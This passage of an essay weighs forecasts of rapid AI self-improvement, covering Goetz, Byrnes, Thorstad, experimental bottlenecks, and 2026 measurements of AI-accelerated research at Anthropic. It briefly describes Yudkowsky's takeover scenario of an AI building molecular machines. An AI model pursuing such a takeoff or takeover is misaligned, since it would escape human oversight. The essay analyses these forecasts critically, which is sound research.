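Yudkowsky made a large error when he guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind as capable as a person's. The review concludes that Hanson did somewhat better overall. But a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

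That objection has some merit. Language models depend on accumulated content, as Hanson expected, but a general method could absorb it from existing text, so nobody had to enter it fact by fact. Yudkowsky was right that such a method would beat hand-coded facts, although it needed far more computing power and human knowledge than he supposed. None of these predictions tests whether an AI system could improve itself within weeks, which was the main point of the debate.

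### Goetz's comparison of evolution with science

Phil Goetz made a more extreme forecast in *Information theory and FOOM*, a post on LessWrong. "Foom" is slang for an AI system's sudden growth in ability. His argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced most genetic information early. About 64% of protein domains, the modules from which proteins are built, are more than two billion years old.
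2. Intelligence came late. With half of the information in human DNA one could build at best a bacterium, Goetz says, and with 95–99% a chimpanzee. Each further bit of genetic information has therefore bought more intelligence than the last.
3. Science has gone the other way. The number of scientists and papers doubled every 10 to 15 years, while important knowledge took 50 to 100 years to double between 1600 and 1940.
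4. Getting knowledge from data is like getting intelligence from genes.
5. People have therefore found only a minute share of what their data imply, and an AI system that used data as well as evolution used genes could discover vastly more.

Goetz puts this into formulas. If genetic information i grows with the logarithm of time t, and intelligence grows as eᵗ, then intelligence grows as e raised to the power eⁱ. By that formula, going from three units of information to four multiplies intelligence by about a quadrillion. He admits he hasn't done the work to support these particular functions and calls his assumptions irresponsible.

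The formulas have a more basic problem. Intelligence has no natural unit, so anyone can make its growth look explosive by choosing a suitable scale. The importance of the last few percent of DNA may also be an illusion. The last digit of a telephone number determines whether you reach someone, but it contains no more information than the other digits. Similarly, a late genetic change may have worked only because so much of the brain was already in place.

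The argument fails at its fourth step, which Goetz marks "(Weak point.)". Genes help to build an animal, which then takes in more information through its senses, so they don't imply intelligence in the way that data imply a theory. Goetz says in the comments that more complex creatures extract more information from their surroundings, but he counts this as part of the output. Scientists with a fixed set of data get no such extra information. If the data contain i bits, nobody can get more than i bits of information about the world from them. If an AI system drew e to the power eⁱ times as many conclusions, most of them would be logical consequences of what it already knew.

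His argument leaves open the more modest possibility that people miss a good deal of what their data contain. This is Yudkowsky's claim, and Goetz's formulas don't help establish how much people miss.

### Byrnes on who will design the learner

Steven Byrnes thinks engineers won't need to imitate evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he expects people to write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves, rather than have an automatic process discover a human-level algorithm that they don't understand. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to the program code, a person's lifetime learning to training, and natural selection to the engineers.

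Byrnes notes that people who copy nature rarely copy evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of aircraft. People also wrote the best-known learning algorithms. Byrnes argues that automatic search is good at finding programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm takes so much compute to run that testing millions of them would be impractical, but it works by fairly simple principles that a person can understand.

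Later results have blurred this distinction. Oh and colleagues used an automated search to find a reinforcement learning rule that beat human-designed ones, but Byrnes allows for searches of that kind, which adjust a human design. Language models are a harder case for him because they gained the ability to learn within a session from ordinary training, without anyone coding it in. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doubted that this type of learning would be enough for AGI. It has since made AI systems much more capable.

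In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that a more brain-like method could bring a sudden gain. He believes that until researchers understand the main parts of the cortex's fairly simple learning algorithm, their attempts will look unimpressive next to language models. Once a version does something impressive, he expects it to need perhaps 30 person-years or less of further research to surpass people at almost everything. He also expects that powerful computers to run it would already exist.

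This forecast combines several uncertain claims. Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex learns from scratch, and a simple algorithm could still have many settings that take years to get right. Partly correct versions might also be useful, and companies would then improve them gradually and in public over several years. The history of language models suggests this, since each generation was useful enough to attract funding for the next. Byrnes can answer that language models are a different kind of system, but then their record can't support his forecast either, and no brain-like system exists yet to test it on.

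### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. For example, a 1960 model fitted world population growth well but implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

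Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the research effort grew 18-fold. He sees no reason why AI research should be an exception, even if AI systems do the research.

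AI progress can still speed up when returns to research are falling. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes m times as much research as the one before, and also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do per month. The time between doublings is then multiplied by m/2 each round, so progress speeds up if m is 1.5 and slows down if m is 3.

The 43 years of chip figures cover 21 or 22 doublings, so an 18-fold increase in research means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. This puts m at about 1.14, well below 2. If better chips had also produced proportionally more research, progress would have accelerated. So Thorstad's example doesn't show that falling returns would stop an AI system that did its own research.

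The calculation leaves out a lot. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't usually double the number of discoveries, and Yudkowsky himself believes that science gains little from extra people. Chip makers also needed factories, which a program can't copy. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the corresponding returns for software and found values on both sides of the threshold.

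Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process by any factor, however large, and the remaining tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, though that would still be a very large gain. Thorstad says falling returns may not seriously hinder progress a short way beyond current knowledge, so his case is mainly against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude.

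### What thinking faster cannot replace

Some bottlenecks remain no matter how well the learner is designed. To learn a fact about the world, it needs data that depend on that fact, and getting those data may require an experiment. Suppose each experiment takes a week and reveals one bit of a hidden 20-bit string. A learner that can run all 20 experiments at once will know the string after a week, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, it will need 20 weeks, even if it thinks a million times faster than a person.

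A better learner can still save time by choosing more informative experiments, running more of them in parallel, or noticing that old data already contain the answer. Yudkowsky compares a fast AI system to a high-speed civilisation trapped in a box with slow internet access. It would try to build faster tools, and he expects the total delay to look short from outside. But the length of the delay depends on the subject. A study of whether a drug prevents disease over ten years can't finish in a week unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

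In Yudkowsky's scenario for a rapid takeoff, an AI system works out how proteins fold and uses this to make molecular machines. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists determined by experiment over several decades. Its design made much better use of those data than earlier programs did, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it also needed the accumulated content that Hanson emphasised.

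Mathematics has fewer delays of this kind, because a proof requires no new observations and a computer can check it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved problem 728 in a collection of questions by Paul Erdős. They wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what Erdős meant. His wording was unclear, so people had to settle on a sensible interpretation. People also chose the problem, which was far easier than the most famous open ones.

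In a biology project announced the next month, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design recipes for producing a protein outside living cells, and robots tested them in a laboratory. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. The model could propose thousands of recipes at once, but it needed the test results before it could improve on them. The project covered only one protein and one production system, and people still supplied the robots with materials and helped improve the procedures. One proof and one recipe aren't enough to establish how much AI speeds up either subject as a whole.

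AI research falls between the two. Programs can check code within minutes, but testing whether a new training method works in a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

By 2026 researchers could compare these forecasts with measurements. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The findings do not show that AI systems caused it by helping with research.

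METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share.

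Anthropic asks the narrower question of whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It had reported no such doubling when METR's figures appeared. The two findings are compatible. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval, so METR's estimate doesn't rule out a doubling caused by AI. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

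Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it would help competitors go faster. METR's measure covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress on other work may have been slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company's progress did not speed up nearly as much. That would be expected if other parts of the work had become bottlenecks.

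People were still directing most of the research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate for September. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But employees described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could change soon.

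A near-doubling over about a year is far slower than the takeoff within weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described in the debate with Hanson, but faster than one would expect if falling returns were already cancelling out the help from AI. It doesn't show whether the gains will compound. Researchers who adopt a good assistant may speed up once and then continue at the new pace, whereas under a feedback loop the pace would keep rising as each model helped to build a better one. METR saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months, but its view had changed during the study, and it warned that it might have missed some bottlenecks.
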